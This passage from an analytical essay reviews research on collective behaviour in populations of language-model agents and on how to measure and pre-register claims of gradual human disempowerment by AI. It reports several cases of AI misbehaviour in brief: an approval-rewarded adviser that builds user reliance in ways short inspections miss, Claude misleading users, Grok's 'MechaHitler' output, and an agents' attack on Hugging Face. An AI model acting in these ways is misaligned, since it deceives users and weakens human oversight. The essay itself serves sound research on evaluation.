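A null model is a simple model of what researchers would see if the claimed collective effect were absent. The 25 voters described earlier are an example, since their majority magnified a 60% lean to about 85% even though no voter influenced another.

Flint and colleagues, who include all three researchers from the first study, compared groups of language models with a null model of the naming game. In the null model, one agent says a name it knows. If the other agent knows it too, both forget every other name. Otherwise, the other agent adds it to its list. An agent that knows both names chooses its favourite with a fixed probability, regardless of its past interactions. A population of these agents magnifies any preference its members share, so the name they favour should win more often over many runs. If they have no preference, neither name has an advantage.

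The researchers ran groups of 24 agents 1,000 times for each of eleven word pairs and four models. They found three departures from what single agents preferred at the start.

- Amplification: the group chose the favoured word more consistently than its members did, as with "Mexican" over "American".
- Induction: neutral agents formed a group with a preference, as with "African" over "White".
- Reversal: the group favoured the word its members had initially disfavoured. Single Llama agents leaned towards "straight", but groups of them settled on "gay".

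Amplification is evidence of something new only if it is stronger than the null model predicts, because the null model also produces some amplification. Induction and reversal contradict the null model outright. With 1,000 runs, a truly neutral population would rarely fall outside 47% to 53% by chance.

The null model fit Phi-4, a Microsoft model, best, though Phi-4 groups still departed strongly from it for five of the eleven pairs. Llama groups, by contrast, chose the same word in nearly every run. The word a group settled on could also differ between models whose agents began with almost identical leanings. For "her" and "his", Phi-4 and Qwen groups settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his", a difference that could not have been predicted from the agents' first choices.

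Chance also had less effect on the outcome in larger groups, and in large enough groups every run that reached agreement ended on the same word. This took only two Llama agents for one word pair and about 10,000 Qwen agents for another. The reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only in groups of six or more, so a developer who tested only groups of up to five would have missed it.

Running 10,000 language models for hundreds of rounds would be very expensive. Flint and colleagues instead recorded how likely a single model was to choose each word for every possible memory, and had simulated agents choose words with those probabilities. In a check of 64 memories, the recorded probabilities differed from the model's actual choices at the 5% significance level in four cases, when chance alone would produce about three. This confirms that someone can work out the group's behaviour from a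 single agent, provided they test the agent with every memory it might have.

The eleven pairs came from a list of words already known to elicit bias, so they can show that reversals happen but not how common reversals are in general.

### Conformity against bias

In May 2026, De Marzo and colleagues tested whether a group recovers or stays put when most of its agents start on the side that the model disfavours. They ran populations of 50 agents with nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, such as mandatory and voluntary voting. At each step, the program picks one agent, shows it a shuffled list of the other agents' opinions, and asks which opinion it wants to support. The agent has no memory and isn't told its own previous opinion.

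Let *m* be the number of agents supporting opinion A minus the number supporting B, divided by the size of the group. It is 1 if everyone supports A, −1 if everyone supports B, and 0 if the group is evenly split. For almost all models and opinions, the probability that the next agent chooses A fits the same formula:

P(*m*) = ½{tanh[β(*m* + *h*)] + 1}

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The number β measures conformity, or how strongly the agent follows the majority. At β = 0, the agent ignores the others and chooses at random. The number *h* measures bias, and is positive if the agent leans towards A when the others are evenly split. For example, with β = 2 and *h* = 0.1, an agent chooses A 60% of the time when the group is evenly split, but only 4% when 95% of the group supports B.

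Physicists use this formula for magnets. Each atom tends to line up with the other atoms, which corresponds to conformity, and with any outside magnetic field, which corresponds to bias.

If we count a choice of A as 1 and a choice of B as −1, the average choice is 2P(*m*) − 1, which equals tanh[β(*m* + *h*)]. The group stops drifting when the average new choice matches the opinions already in the group:

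*m* = tanh[β(*m* + *h*)]

If the bias favours A, *h* is positive. Plotted against *m*, the left side of this equation is a straight line with slope 1, and the right side is an S-curve whose steepest slope is β. The group can stay at any point where the two cross. If β is 1 or less, the curve is never steeper than the line, so they cross only once, on the A side. If β is above 1 and the bias is small, they cross three times. At one crossing, most agents support A, and at another, most support B. The third lies between them and is a tipping point, from which the slightest change sends the group towards one side or the other.

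A larger bias shifts the curve to the left, which brings the tipping point and the B crossing closer together. At a critical bias, *h*<sub>c</sub>, they merge into a single point where the curve just touches the line. With any more bias, the group has no equilibrium on the B side. Deriving *h*<sub>c</sub> takes four steps.

1. Where the curve touches the line, both have slope 1. The slope of the curve is β(1 − tanh²[β(*m* + *h*)]), so this expression equals 1.
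2. At that point tanh[β(*m* + *h*)] also equals *m*, so β(1 − *m*²) = 1. On the B side *m* is negative, which gives *m* = −√(1 − 1/β).
3. Applying artanh, the inverse of tanh, to both sides of *m* = tanh[β(*m* + *h*)] gives artanh(*m*) = β(*m* + *h*), so *h* = artanh(*m*)/β − *m*.
4. Putting the value of *m* from step 2 into step 3 gives the boundary:

*h*<sub>c</sub> = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh√(1 − 1/β)

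For β = 2, the square root is about 0.707 and its artanh about 0.881, so *h*<sub>c</sub> is 0.707 − 0.441, or about 0.27. A bias of 0.1 is below this value, so if more than about 60% of a group's agents start on B, the group should drift to a state in which about 48 of the 50 support B, although every one of them leans towards A. A group with a bias of 0.4 should move to A even if everyone starts on B. From that start, the first agent asked has about an 8% chance of switching to A, and each switch makes the next one more likely.

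Stronger conformity lets a majority override a larger bias. At β = 3 the boundary is about 0.43, so the group with a bias of 0.4 could get stuck too. A group of 50 will eventually escape by chance, so a claim that it is stuck must specify a time period.

### How the prediction fared

De Marzo and colleagues estimated β and *h* for each model and opinion pair to determine whether it lay inside or outside the boundary. For each model, they chose 20 pairs at random and ran ten simulations of each, starting with about 95% of the agents holding the disfavoured opinion. Groups inside the boundary tended to keep that opinion, and groups outside it switched to the favoured one.

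This success is not very surprising. The agents remember nothing and respond only to the list they see, so an accurate curve for one agent largely determines what the group will do. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) makes this point about its own similar experiments, calling such agreement "expected for agents that decide only on what they are shown". The check mostly confirms that the researchers measured the curve well and that 50 agents are enough for the formula to work.

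The claim that real models would fall inside the boundary at all was riskier, because every group would have recovered if agents had paid little attention to each other or had held strong biases on every question. Instead, more than 60% of the opinion pairs were inside the boundary for Google's Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for GPT-5 mini.

The Gemma groups show both outcomes. On whether society should classify people by gender self-identification or biological sex, they always settled on self-identification when the agents started evenly split. When 70% of the agents started out favoring biological sex, only some runs recovered, and when 90% did, almost none recovered. But the groups described earlier that always settled on renewable energy also ran on Gemma, and groups running on the small model Llama 3.1 8B recovered from every starting point on the gender question.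 These last two results contradict the claim that conformity traps all AI populations.

The theory also predicts what happens after outside pressure ends. The researchers added agents that never changed their opinion, then removed them. On the gender question, 35 of these agents were enough to move a Gemma group of 50 to the disfavoured side, where it stayed after they left. On renewable energy, even 225 had no lasting effect. Across models and opinions, the number needed to tip a group was close to what the formula predicted.

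Not every population keeps a new opinion after the pressure ends. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani (2026) found that the average behaviour of their groups returned towards its earlier level, as expected if a group has only one stable state. The two results are compatible because Magistrali and Shani used Llama 3.1 8B, which conformed relatively weakly in the experiments by De Marzo and colleagues.

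De Marzo and colleagues expect the problem to worsen as models become more capable, because larger models tended to conform more than smaller ones in the same family. The evidence for this is mixed. The difference was pronounced in only one of the three families they compared, and in the other two the larger models also had slightly stronger biases, which helps a group recover. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites simulations of online forums in which smaller models conformed more and models trained to reason resisted more. De Marzo and colleagues had turned off or minimized reasoning in the models that had it. Running the same opinion pairs with reasoning turned on would be a simple test of whether it matters.

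### Shared bias or real influence

When 400 copies of a model agree, they may have influenced each other, or each may have given the answer it would have given anyway. The final vote looks the same in both cases, so *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (De Nobili, 2026) separates the two explanations by looking at how each agent answered when its neighbours disagreed with it.

His agents sit on a square grid, and each is in one of two states, yes or no. The program repeatedly picks an agent, tells it the states of its four neighbours, and asks which state it would like to have. For each answer, De Nobili records *k*, the number of neighbours saying yes minus the number saying no, which runs from −4 to 4. He then fits the log-odds of a yes, meaning the logarithm of the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no, to this line:

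log-odds of yes = 2(*h* + *Jk*)

Here *J* is the influence of a single neighbour, and *h* is the agent's own bias, on a different scale from the *h* in the formula for P(*m*). If neighbours have no influence, *J* is zero and the line is flat. An agent with no bias has an *h* of zero and says yes half the time when its neighbours are evenly split. The method needs only a record of the answers, so anyone who can query a model can use it.

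For Llama 3.1 8B at the lowest randomness setting, *J* was about 0.35 and *h* was about 2.8. The table compares the model's resulting chance of answering yes with that of a hypothetical agent that follows its neighbours just as strongly but has no bias.

| Neighbours | Llama 3.1 8B | Same influence, no bias |
|---|---|---|
| All four say yes | Over 99.9% | 94% |
| Two say yes, two say no | 99.6% | 50% |
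| All four say no | 94% | 6% |

The Llama agents would nearly all say yes even if everyone around them said no. On a large grid of this kind, neighbours' influence alone can produce lasting agreement only if *J* is above about 0.44, so the Llama agents' consensus depended on the bias. The other two models in the study, small versions of Phi-4 and Mistral, responded to their neighbours even less.

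De Nobili also swapped the words, so that the state previously called "yes" was now called "no". Groups of Llama and Phi agents then lined up about as strongly in the opposite state, which means they were following the word "yes".

In Llama, the bias is 2.8 and the influence of one neighbour is 0.35, an eightfold difference that he describes as nearly an order of magnitude. Four neighbours who agree have a combined influence of 1.4, so the bias is only twice as strong as that. This still supports his conclusion that agreement among copies of these models adds little evidence to what a single copy would say.

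His rival explanation is a good objection to treating agreement as proof of influence. But it doesn't explain the trapped groups that De Marzo and colleagues found, because those groups settled on the opinion their members leaned against, which a shared bias can't cause by itself. It also doesn't explain the reversals that Flint and colleagues found, as long as "bias" means the lean that agents showed at the start.

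The two sets of results are also consistent. In the terms of the earlier formula, De Nobili's figures for Llama give a conformity of β = 4 × 0.35 = 1.4 and a bias of 2.8/1.4 = 2. The boundary for β = 1.4 is a bias of about 0.11. It assumes that every agent sees every other, which isn't true on a grid, but a bias of 2 is so far above it that we should still expect no trapped groups.

Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, estimated three biases in conversations between models, separately from any real influence the models had on each other. The biases are towards the model's default view, towards agreeing with whatever statement the prompt contains, and towards the view of whichever agent spoke first. The second bias could also produce what looks like conformity. An agent that sees "fossil fuels"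 47 times in a list might choose it because the phrase is frequent rather than because other agents support it.

De Marzo and colleagues tried five wordings of their prompt, and agents followed the majority under all of them, though some opinion pairs could move across the boundary. But every wording presented the list as the views of other agents or participants. A useful control would show the same phrases equally often but describe them as something else, such as labels from a filing system. If agents followed the list just as closely, "conformity" would be a misleading name for their behavior. The groups would still get trapped, but the result would be weaker evidence about agents that see each other's decisions in some other form.

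### What "aligned" means here

These groups count as aligned if they settle on the side they choose when they start evenly split, whether or not anyone wants that side to prevail. By this definition, a Gemma group that ends up supporting biological sex classification is misaligned, though many people would disagree.

This thin definition makes the claims easy to test. The researchers measure a lean, run the group, and check whether the group's result matches the lean. To test a claim about human interests, they would first have to decide whose wishes count, how long to wait for harm, and how much influence people would otherwise have had, and people could dispute each of those decisions.

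The populations are simple in other ways too. Each consists of copies of one model, and each agent chooses between two options. In a mixed population, the biases of different models might cancel out, but De Marzo and colleagues found that most pairs of models lean in similar directions, so mixing may not help much. A third option, such as a compromise or a refusal to choose, could let a group leave a state it would otherwise be stuck in. The agents also learn nothing about the question except what others think. An agent that processes insurance claims can read the customer's file, and good evidence there might act like a strong bias towards the right answer. If so, many real decisions would fall outside the boundary, but nobody has shown this.

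### What a test of deployed systems would need

The formula for trapped groups assumes that every agent sees every other. Deployed agents are more likely to see only a few others each, and Baumann and Starnini found that this can make a prediction wrong. They simulated networks of 1,000 agents that decide whether to share a political post after learning how many of the accounts they follow have shared it. When 20% of those accounts had shared a post, an agent that followed 10 accounts shared it at most 1% of the time, while an agent that followed 100 shared it between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. Predictions that ignored the number of accounts followed were wrong, most of all in networks where some agents followed far more accounts than others. Predictions based on agents tested with the right number mostly succeeded. So investigators would have to test each agent with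 the information it will see when deployed.

They would also need an outcome that matters apart from the agents' leanings. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took a step in this direction in *Human Values Matter*, with a simulated community called CIVA. Its 25 GPT-4o agents choose among three factories to work in and can message, give resources to or attack one another. Each needs about one unit of resources a day to survive. The researchers used the prompt to strengthen or remove a particular value, such as benevolence, and measured population size over time.

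In the CIVA experiments, removing benevolence from every agent made the population collapse quickly, and removing it from about a quarter of them was enough to cause an abrupt change. Surprisingly, removing respect for tradition made the community more stable. Unlike in the opinion experiments, a CIVA community can behave exactly as its members' values would suggest and still fail, because survival is measured separately.

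CIVA is far from testing whether obedient agents fail people, because the researchers put the faulty values in themselves and the community that survives or collapses consists of machines. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a stress test with scarce resources that doesn't predict what would happen in richer or better-regulated settings. They add that steering a model through its prompt has only temporary effects, and that the exact thresholds for collapse depend on the model. A language model also labelled the agents' behaviour, using categories such as deception and betrayal, and it may share their biases.

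Observing agents already in use avoids the artificial setting of an experiment but makes causes harder to identify. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* mentions studies of about 32,000 agents on Chirper.ai, a social network for language models. The studies found both social influence and homophily, the tendency to connect with similar agents. If two connected agents post the same opinion, one may have persuaded the other, or they may have connected because they already agreed.

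Suppose an insurer uses AI agents to decide insurance claims. It could randomly assign each claim either to agents that see each other's recent decisions or to identical agents that work alone. Independent assessors, who don't know what the agents decided, would determine which customers were entitled to payment. Because all the agents have the same bias, a difference in error rates between the two groups would come from the agents' access to each other's decisions.

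| Valid claims rejected by agents working alone | By connected agents | What this would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% | Interaction makes the agents serve customers worse |
| 12% | 12% | The fault is in the individual agents |
| 5% | 5% | No collective fault of this kind |
| 12% | 5% | Interaction corrects individual faults |

Only the first result would support a claim of collective misalignment that customers have reason to care about. The insurer would also have to decide that a 5% error rate is acceptable for agents working alone before calling the fault purely collective.

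The insurer would need many separate groups of connected agents. If it ran 1,000 agents as 20 groups of 50, it would have closer to 20 independent results than 1,000, because agents in the same group influence each other. One group that got stuck on rejecting claims could noticeably raise the average. The insurer should report each group's results as well as the average, and check whether the bad groups began with an unlucky run of rejections. If they did, starting each group with a different set of past decisions might be an easy fix.

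Such an experiment could show that a company's agents collectively fail its customers. It wouldn't test Kulveit and colleagues' gradual disempowerment thesis, because it doesn't vary how much the company needs people.

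## Indicators fixed in advance

Researchers can test parts of the disempowerment argument on oil states and simulated agents. To test it on a society adopting AI, believers and sceptics would have to agree beforehand on what to measure and which results would count against each side.

### What to measure

Kulveit and colleagues propose measures for each of the three systems they discuss.

| System | Proposed measures |
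|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's share of output; AI's share, counted separately from labour and capital; the fraction of major company decisions that AI mainly makes; how much AI spends without supervision |
| Culture | How much popular content people create rather than AI; how common and how deep relationships between people and AI are; how well AI can persuade people or invent ideologies |
| State | How complex laws are; what role AI plays in courts, policymaking and security; whether democratic procedures still change outcomes |

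They would also track how a change in one system affects the others, for example by recording how much AI takes part in lobbying.

Most of these measures show how much AI does. Only the last one in the table is directly about whether people get their way, and it is probably the hardest to quantify. The complexity of laws is easier to measure, but it could mislead. Tax codes were hard to read long before AI, and an AI system might write short, clear laws that citizens cannot change.

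None of the measures has a threshold. Kulveit and colleagues leave open the question of when human influence becomes critically compromised. Until someone sets a threshold, believers and sceptics can disagree about whether any given level or rise is alarming or harmless, with no agreed way to settle it.

The website *Tracking AI Influence* gathers measures of AI's influence over important parts of society. Duvenaud told Wiblin that his co-author Deger Turan, who runs the forecasting site Metaculus, was working with others on a Gradual Disempowerment Index. Duvenaud expects this to be hard because a claim like "humans won't be able to advocate for their own interests" is very vague. Measuring it, he said, requires defining what a group wants and what would have happened otherwise.

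### Using AI without losing influence

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that many proposed measures don't separate empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. For example, AI might draft 90% of the letters at each of two hospitals. In one, doctors correct the drafts, and in the other they sign them unread. A measure of AI use would give both hospitals the same score.

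One of several other signs the post suggests is whether people can predict what a system will do. For example, an artist who can realise a particular vision has more power than one who types prompts and picks the best result. This sign is useful but unreliable, because a prisoner can predict exactly when the cell door will open but has no power to open it, and a client can direct a lawyer without predicting the lawyer's arguments.

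People could also report whether they feel disempowered. Self-reports are easy to collect but can be unreliable. Sharma and colleagues found chats in which some users were pleased with Claude even though it had misled them.

The most promising suggestion is to test whether human overseers merely approve whatever AI decides. An investigator plants decisions that an overseer ought to reject and counts how many are approved. An overseer who catches 90 of 100 planted errors is exercising some control, while one who catches five is probably approving decisions without reviewing them.

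A commenter on the post points out that planted errors tend to be ones that people already expect and can easily define. The test also misses institutional failures: staff may notice an error and keep quiet for fear of liability, or report it and wait months for a response. Investigators could partly address this by following each planted error until someone corrects the decision, not just until someone flags it.

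### Comparing advice with acting alone

A more formal approach is to compare what people could achieve alone with what they achieve when AI advises them. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, does this for one person and one adviser. Let ε be the person's reliance, meaning the fraction of the time that the person does what the adviser recommends. Reliance changes with each message:

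ε<sub>next</sub> = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here δ is how quickly reliance fades and η is how much each message builds it. If δ is 0 and η is 0.01, someone who starts with no reliance will follow the advice half the time after 69 messages.

Oberman's index of disempowerment is the value the person could have secured alone at the start, minus the value the person can now expect with the adviser. Both are judged by the person's original goals. The index has three parts:

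disempowerment = value already steered away + guarantee lost − benefit of a helpful adviser

Suppose a woman could originally have earned 100 units by managing her own savings. Past advice has tied up some of her money, so she would earn only 90 if she went back to managing alone, a loss of 10. She also follows advice so often that she could be sure of only 60 if the adviser turned against her, a further loss of 30. But the adviser is helpful, and she can expect 95, a credit of 35 over the 60. The index is 10 + 30 − 35 = 5, which is also the difference between 100 and 95.

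If the adviser improved and she could expect 105, the index would fall to −5, suggesting that she had gained from the relationship. But she could still be sure of only 60 if the adviser turned against her. The index as a whole therefore behaves like the outcome definition of misalignment, while the lost guarantee is closer to the influence definition. Anyone who used the index as evidence would have to publish its parts separately, or the two sides would interpret it differently.

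The mathematics can also help researchers choose what to test. Oberman considers an adviser rewarded for the user's approval. Building reliance makes each message slightly less helpful, but users who rely on the adviser approve more readily later. In one numerical example, building reliance doesn't increase the adviser's total reward in sessions of up to 15 messages, but it does in sessions of 16. An inspector who tested the adviser only in short sessions would find nothing wrong with it. A researcher could predict that assistants with long memories, trained on approval, will build more reliance than otherwise identical ones whose memories are wiped daily. The prediction could easily fail, because real assistants may not find the strategy that earns the most reward.

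The index has several limits, most of which Oberman acknowledges. It doesn't measure changes in what the person wants or the loss of skills, as when someone who has followed a navigation app for years can no longer find the way without it. It also doesn't cover people who use advice to form their own plan, such as a driver who hears "turn left", guesses that there is traffic ahead, and takes a third route. And it describes only a single relationship, so it doesn't capture a case where millions of people each keep control of their own assistant but lose influence over the government.

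An AI assistant can also reduce the influence of people it isn't helping. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated an assistant that helps one user on a grid while a bystander pursues its own goals. They measured how much the bystander's moves affect where the bystander ends up. If four equally likely moves lead to four different squares, the bystander has two bits of influence, and if a box blocks every route, it has none. Compared with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random, the trained assistant reduced the bystander's influence in 27% to 96% of the grids, depending on the setup.

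The reference assistant is the counterfactual baseline, and choosing a different one could change those percentages. But the researchers could specify the assistant exactly and run it, which nobody can do with the society we would have had without AI.

### What pre-registration fixes

Pre-registration means publishing a prediction, the measure that will test it, and the rule for judging the result before anyone has seen the data. This makes it much harder to drop a measure because its result was unwelcome, or to move a threshold afterwards.

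Some journals go further and offer registered reports. Before anyone knows the result, reviewers judge the question and the method, and the journal decides whether to publish. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers, using the first hypothesis in each. The results supported that hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

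Scheel and colleagues think that less selective publication, or fewer false positives, plausibly explains part of the difference. The comparison doesn't prove this, because researchers might choose registered reports for hypotheses they already doubt. But it is hard to believe that psychologists' hypotheses are right 96% of the time. If research on collective misalignment worked the same way, dozens of papers might report that AI was disempowering people whether or not it was.

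Registering a plan may achieve less if no journal has committed to publishing the result. According to the encyclopedia article *Registered report*, one comparison found a similar share of positive results in pre-registered and other studies. A register of claims about AI should therefore guarantee that someone publishes the result, even if it is dull.

Pre-registering a bad measure doesn't make it a good one. Someone could correctly predict that AI will write half of all office emails by 2028 and learn nothing about influence. Pre-registration also doesn't ensure that a prediction follows from the theory, which was one of the complaints about the experiment on theories of consciousness.

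A prediction registered in advance can still be vague. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster revisits his prediction that AI wouldn't be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. He first decided that it had clearly failed, then found the matter more ambiguous. People on opposing sides are unlikely to agree on how to score a prediction that its own author can't easily score.

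### Grading AI 2027

The best precedent for scoring a detailed story about AI is AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025. It describes how AI might progress from 2025 to superintelligence in 2027. It is about the speed of AI progress rather than people's influence, but scoring it would raise much the same problems.

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that detailed ones are valuable even when each is unlikely. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether a whole scenario came true. If a scenario contains 15 independent details, each 80% likely, the chance that all of them are right is under 4%.

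In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded each of the predictions for 2025. For the numerical ones, they estimated how fast actual progress was compared with the scenario. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. For example, the scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.

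They deserve credit for publishing numbers that could embarrass them, along with a spreadsheet of the results. But they had to make several decisions after the data were in, and some changed the score a good deal.

| Decision | One choice | Another choice |
|---|---|---|
| How to combine the predictions | Average the categories: 58–66% of the predicted pace | Average the individual predictions: 75%, or 84% using the median |
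| Which forecast to use for the length of coding tasks AI can do | The graph they originally published, which contained an error: 66% | A corrected central forecast: 104% |

They preferred to average the categories because seven of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power. That is a sensible reason, and averaging gave them the lower score. If they had chosen the higher score for an equally sensible reason, readers would have had more cause to wonder whether the score influenced the choice.

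The scenario's predictions of how much AI would speed up AI research also started from an estimate for early 2025 that was too high, which is partly why the speed-up looks far behind schedule. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project explains that it made this estimate before METR's study in which AI tools slowed programmers down. Combined grades caused further confusion. In a discussion on Second Thoughts, someone read a grade of 80% as the score for company revenue, but it was the average for revenue and valuation, and revenue alone was ahead of the prediction.

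Predictions in words were even harder to grade. The scenario predicted that AI systems would have no more public incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, except when users provoked them. Grok then called itself "MechaHitler", partly in response to what users asked and partly on its own. The graders call this a potential counterexample but don't settle whether it is one. A reader of the LessWrong version of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* complained that nobody can grade the claims about alignment until something goes badly wrong. An outsider's earlier review, *Checking in on AI-2027*, was more favorable. It found the predictions for mid-2025 "substantially vindicated" and progress only about a month behind.

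The group returned to the scenario in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and put the pace at roughly 70–90%. That figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 65%, because they had removed some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. They described the section on mid-2026 as more of a miss, since China had apparently not merged its AI projects as it did in the scenario. Their worst result was on public attention to AI. They wondered whether they should have chosen a better measure, because AI seemed much more prominent even though the survey they had named showed no change. They still reported the miss, which seems right, and a better survey can be named for the next round.

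A deeper problem is that if the score is 75% of the predicted pace, they move later events back accordingly. A missed prediction then becomes a delay, and almost any pace above zero is compatible with the forecast. They do allow that events might be "veering off in a different direction entirely", but they don't say what would show this. Supporters of gradual disempowerment would also be tempted to treat missed predictions as delays, so they should say in advance how slow a pace would count against their claim.

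### One complete entry

The following entry is an illustration with invented figures. Suppose a country lets AI take over most of its town councils' office work. A lottery decides which 100 towns switch in January 2028 and which 100 wait until 2034.

| Item | What the two sides register |
|---|---|
| Claim | Councils heed residents less once AI does most of the office work |
| Definition | Influence: whether residents get their way when they disagree with the council's office |
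| Indicator | The share of conflicts in which the council sides with residents. A conflict is a decision on which at least 60% of residents oppose what the office recommends |
| Baseline | The waiting towns in the same years. In 2025–2027 the share was 40% in both groups |
| Threshold | In 2031–2032, the share is at least 8 percentage points lower in the AI towns than in the waiting towns |
| Date | The data end on 31 December 2032, and the judges report by 30 June 2033 |
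| Data source | An independent polling firm picks 20 upcoming decisions per town each year and asks residents about them before the office makes its recommendation. Council minutes show what happened |
| Judge | One person chosen by each side and a chair both accept, none of whom knows which towns use AI |
| No result if | The AI towns have fewer than half as many conflicts as the waiting towns |
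| Probability of reaching the threshold | Believer 70%, sceptic 15% |
| If the threshold is reached | The sceptic accepts that AI office work made these councils less responsive, and doesn't answer that services improved |
| If it isn't | The believer accepts that this version of the claim failed, and doesn't cite the same towns in support of another version |

The polling firm asks residents directly because people may stop complaining when complaints achieve nothing. It asks them early so that the office's recommendation can't shape their answers. AI could still shape opinion in other ways, and the entry wouldn't detect that.

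Without the rule about having too few conflicts, the believer could win because the AI worked well. A good AI office might learn what residents want and recommend it, so most conflicts would disappear. The remaining ones would be difficult, such as demands the town can't afford, and the council would reject a larger share of them. The indicator would then fall even though residents were getting their way more often.

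Someone who starts with equal confidence in the two sides should put the believer's chance of being right at 82% if the towns reach the threshold (0.7 ÷ 0.85) and at 26% if they don't (0.3 ÷ 1.15). The believer's 70% has to allow for the chance that the survey misses a real effect. Otherwise the believer could blame the survey if the towns fell short and keep the original confidence.

The entry tests only part of the disempowerment thesis. The AI towns need fewer human clerks, but they still tax residents and hold elections. If the councils stayed responsive, Kulveit and colleagues could fairly say that taxes and elections had been enough to keep them so. They would have to say this before 2033 and name a case in which resident taxes and elections were gone as well.

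### The sceptic has to register too

A sceptic who gives no number can't be proved wrong, whatever happens. Some sceptics do publish predictions in advance. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a critic of AI 2027 writes that he was looking forward to gloating at Christmas 2027, then realised it wouldn't count unless he registered his predictions publicly. He predicts that AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself by the end of that year, and that "nothing particularly scary happens" beyond the kind of scariness hype had already produced in 2025.

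The date makes his predictions much more useful than a general dismissal. But a judge would have to decide whether the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was particularly scary, and people who disagree about AI will probably disagree about that too. A dollar figure for damage or a number of deaths would have been easier to score.

The two sides' probabilities also have to be far enough apart. If the sceptic gave the towns a 65% chance of reaching the threshold and the believer gave them 70%, reaching it would multiply the odds that the believer is right by only 1.08, and the country would have learned almost nothing from five years of polling. The probabilities might be this close because the sceptic also expects councils to become less responsive, but for reasons unrelated to people's influence. The two sides would then need another indicator.

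Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that forecasters who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict faster progress on benchmarks than those who expected it later. But someone who thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to real ability can expect scores to rise rapidly and still expect human-level AI to take a long time, so high scores wouldn't count against their view.

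The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find better questions by studying which ones AI experts consider the best indicators of catastrophic risk. The experts found *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* among the most informative, according to the question's Manifold page. Both sides of the dispute over collective misalignment could do something similar by writing down their probabilities for fifty possible indicators and keeping the few on which they differ most.

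### False alarms and weak tests

A single indicator might miss the harm, which is a reason to track many. Political scientists have done this for a claim about a whole society. Metaculus' *U.S. Democracy Threat Index* (2025) uses 39 indicators chosen by Bright Line Watch, a group that monitors democratic norms. They cover areas such as elections, civil liberties and the rule of law. Each is a specific event that could happen within a two-year period, such as courts blocking the certification of an election because of fraud claims. The index is the average probability that forecasters give to these events.

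Fixing the list in advance didn't end the argument about bias. A commenter complained that left-wing academics had listed what they expected the current administration to do and left out questions that might make it look good. Metaculus answered that the group had also criticised the previous administration and that outlets across the political spectrum cite its research.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* raises a subtler problem with the figures for 2021 to 2024, which Metaculus filled in later. The group wrote its questions in 2025, when people were worried about new threats such as bribes paid through cryptocurrency, and it may have found it boring to ask about things that had already happened. Either could make earlier years look better than they were. According to the essay, the index should improve with age as long as the questions stay the same, because nobody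 in 2025 could tailor them to the politics of 2035.

A list of indicators for collective misalignment should therefore count only what happens after its publication, and each side should choose half of it.

Even a fair list can produce false alarms. In the earlier example of 20 indicators, a believer who needed only one of them to be met could claim success 64% of the time even if AI were harmless.

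Sceptics can read too much into a weak test that finds no effect. A test's power is its chance of detecting a real effect. Suppose a test with 30% power and a 5% false-alarm rate finds nothing. The probability of that result is 0.70 if the claim is true and 0.95 if it is false, so the result multiplies the odds on the claim by 0.70 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.74. This lowers a 50% probability that the claim is true to 42%. With 90% power, the same result would multiply the odds by 0.10 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.11, and lower the probability from 50% to below 10%. A sceptic who cites a study that found no effect should therefore state its power.

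Combining many weak indicators can help with both problems if both sides fix the rule beforehand. Suppose each of the 20 indicators has a 5% chance of being triggered if the claim is false and a 30% chance if it is true.

| Rule | Chance of passing if the claim is false | Chance of passing if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| At least one indicator trips | 64% | Over 99% |
| At least four trip | 1.6% | 89% |

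Under the second rule, the combined test is far better than any single indicator. But the calculation assumes that the indicators are independent, and social indicators seldom are. A recession could cut wages, reduce tax revenue and make governments less generous all at once, triggering half the indicators even if AI played no part. If all 20 always moved together, they would provide no more evidence than one. Researchers could check how often the indicators moved together in past recessions, and raise the threshold if they often did.

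### When people aim at the indicator

Once an indicator matters, people have a reason to manipulate it. If regulators measure how many AI decisions a person approves, a company can hire people to approve everything. If a ministry punishes councils that ignore residents, a council can let residents win disputes about park benches and ignore them on the budget.

This is a good argument against crude indicators. Planted errors would expose the company's approvers. In the model entry, the polling firm picks the decisions, so the council can't fill the list with trivial ones about things like park benches, though the firm should also weight each decision by how much money it involves. Auditors could keep some indicators secret until the end by lodging them with a notary. Some attempts to hit a target are harmless. If a council starts following residents on important matters just to improve its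 score, residents still gain influence.

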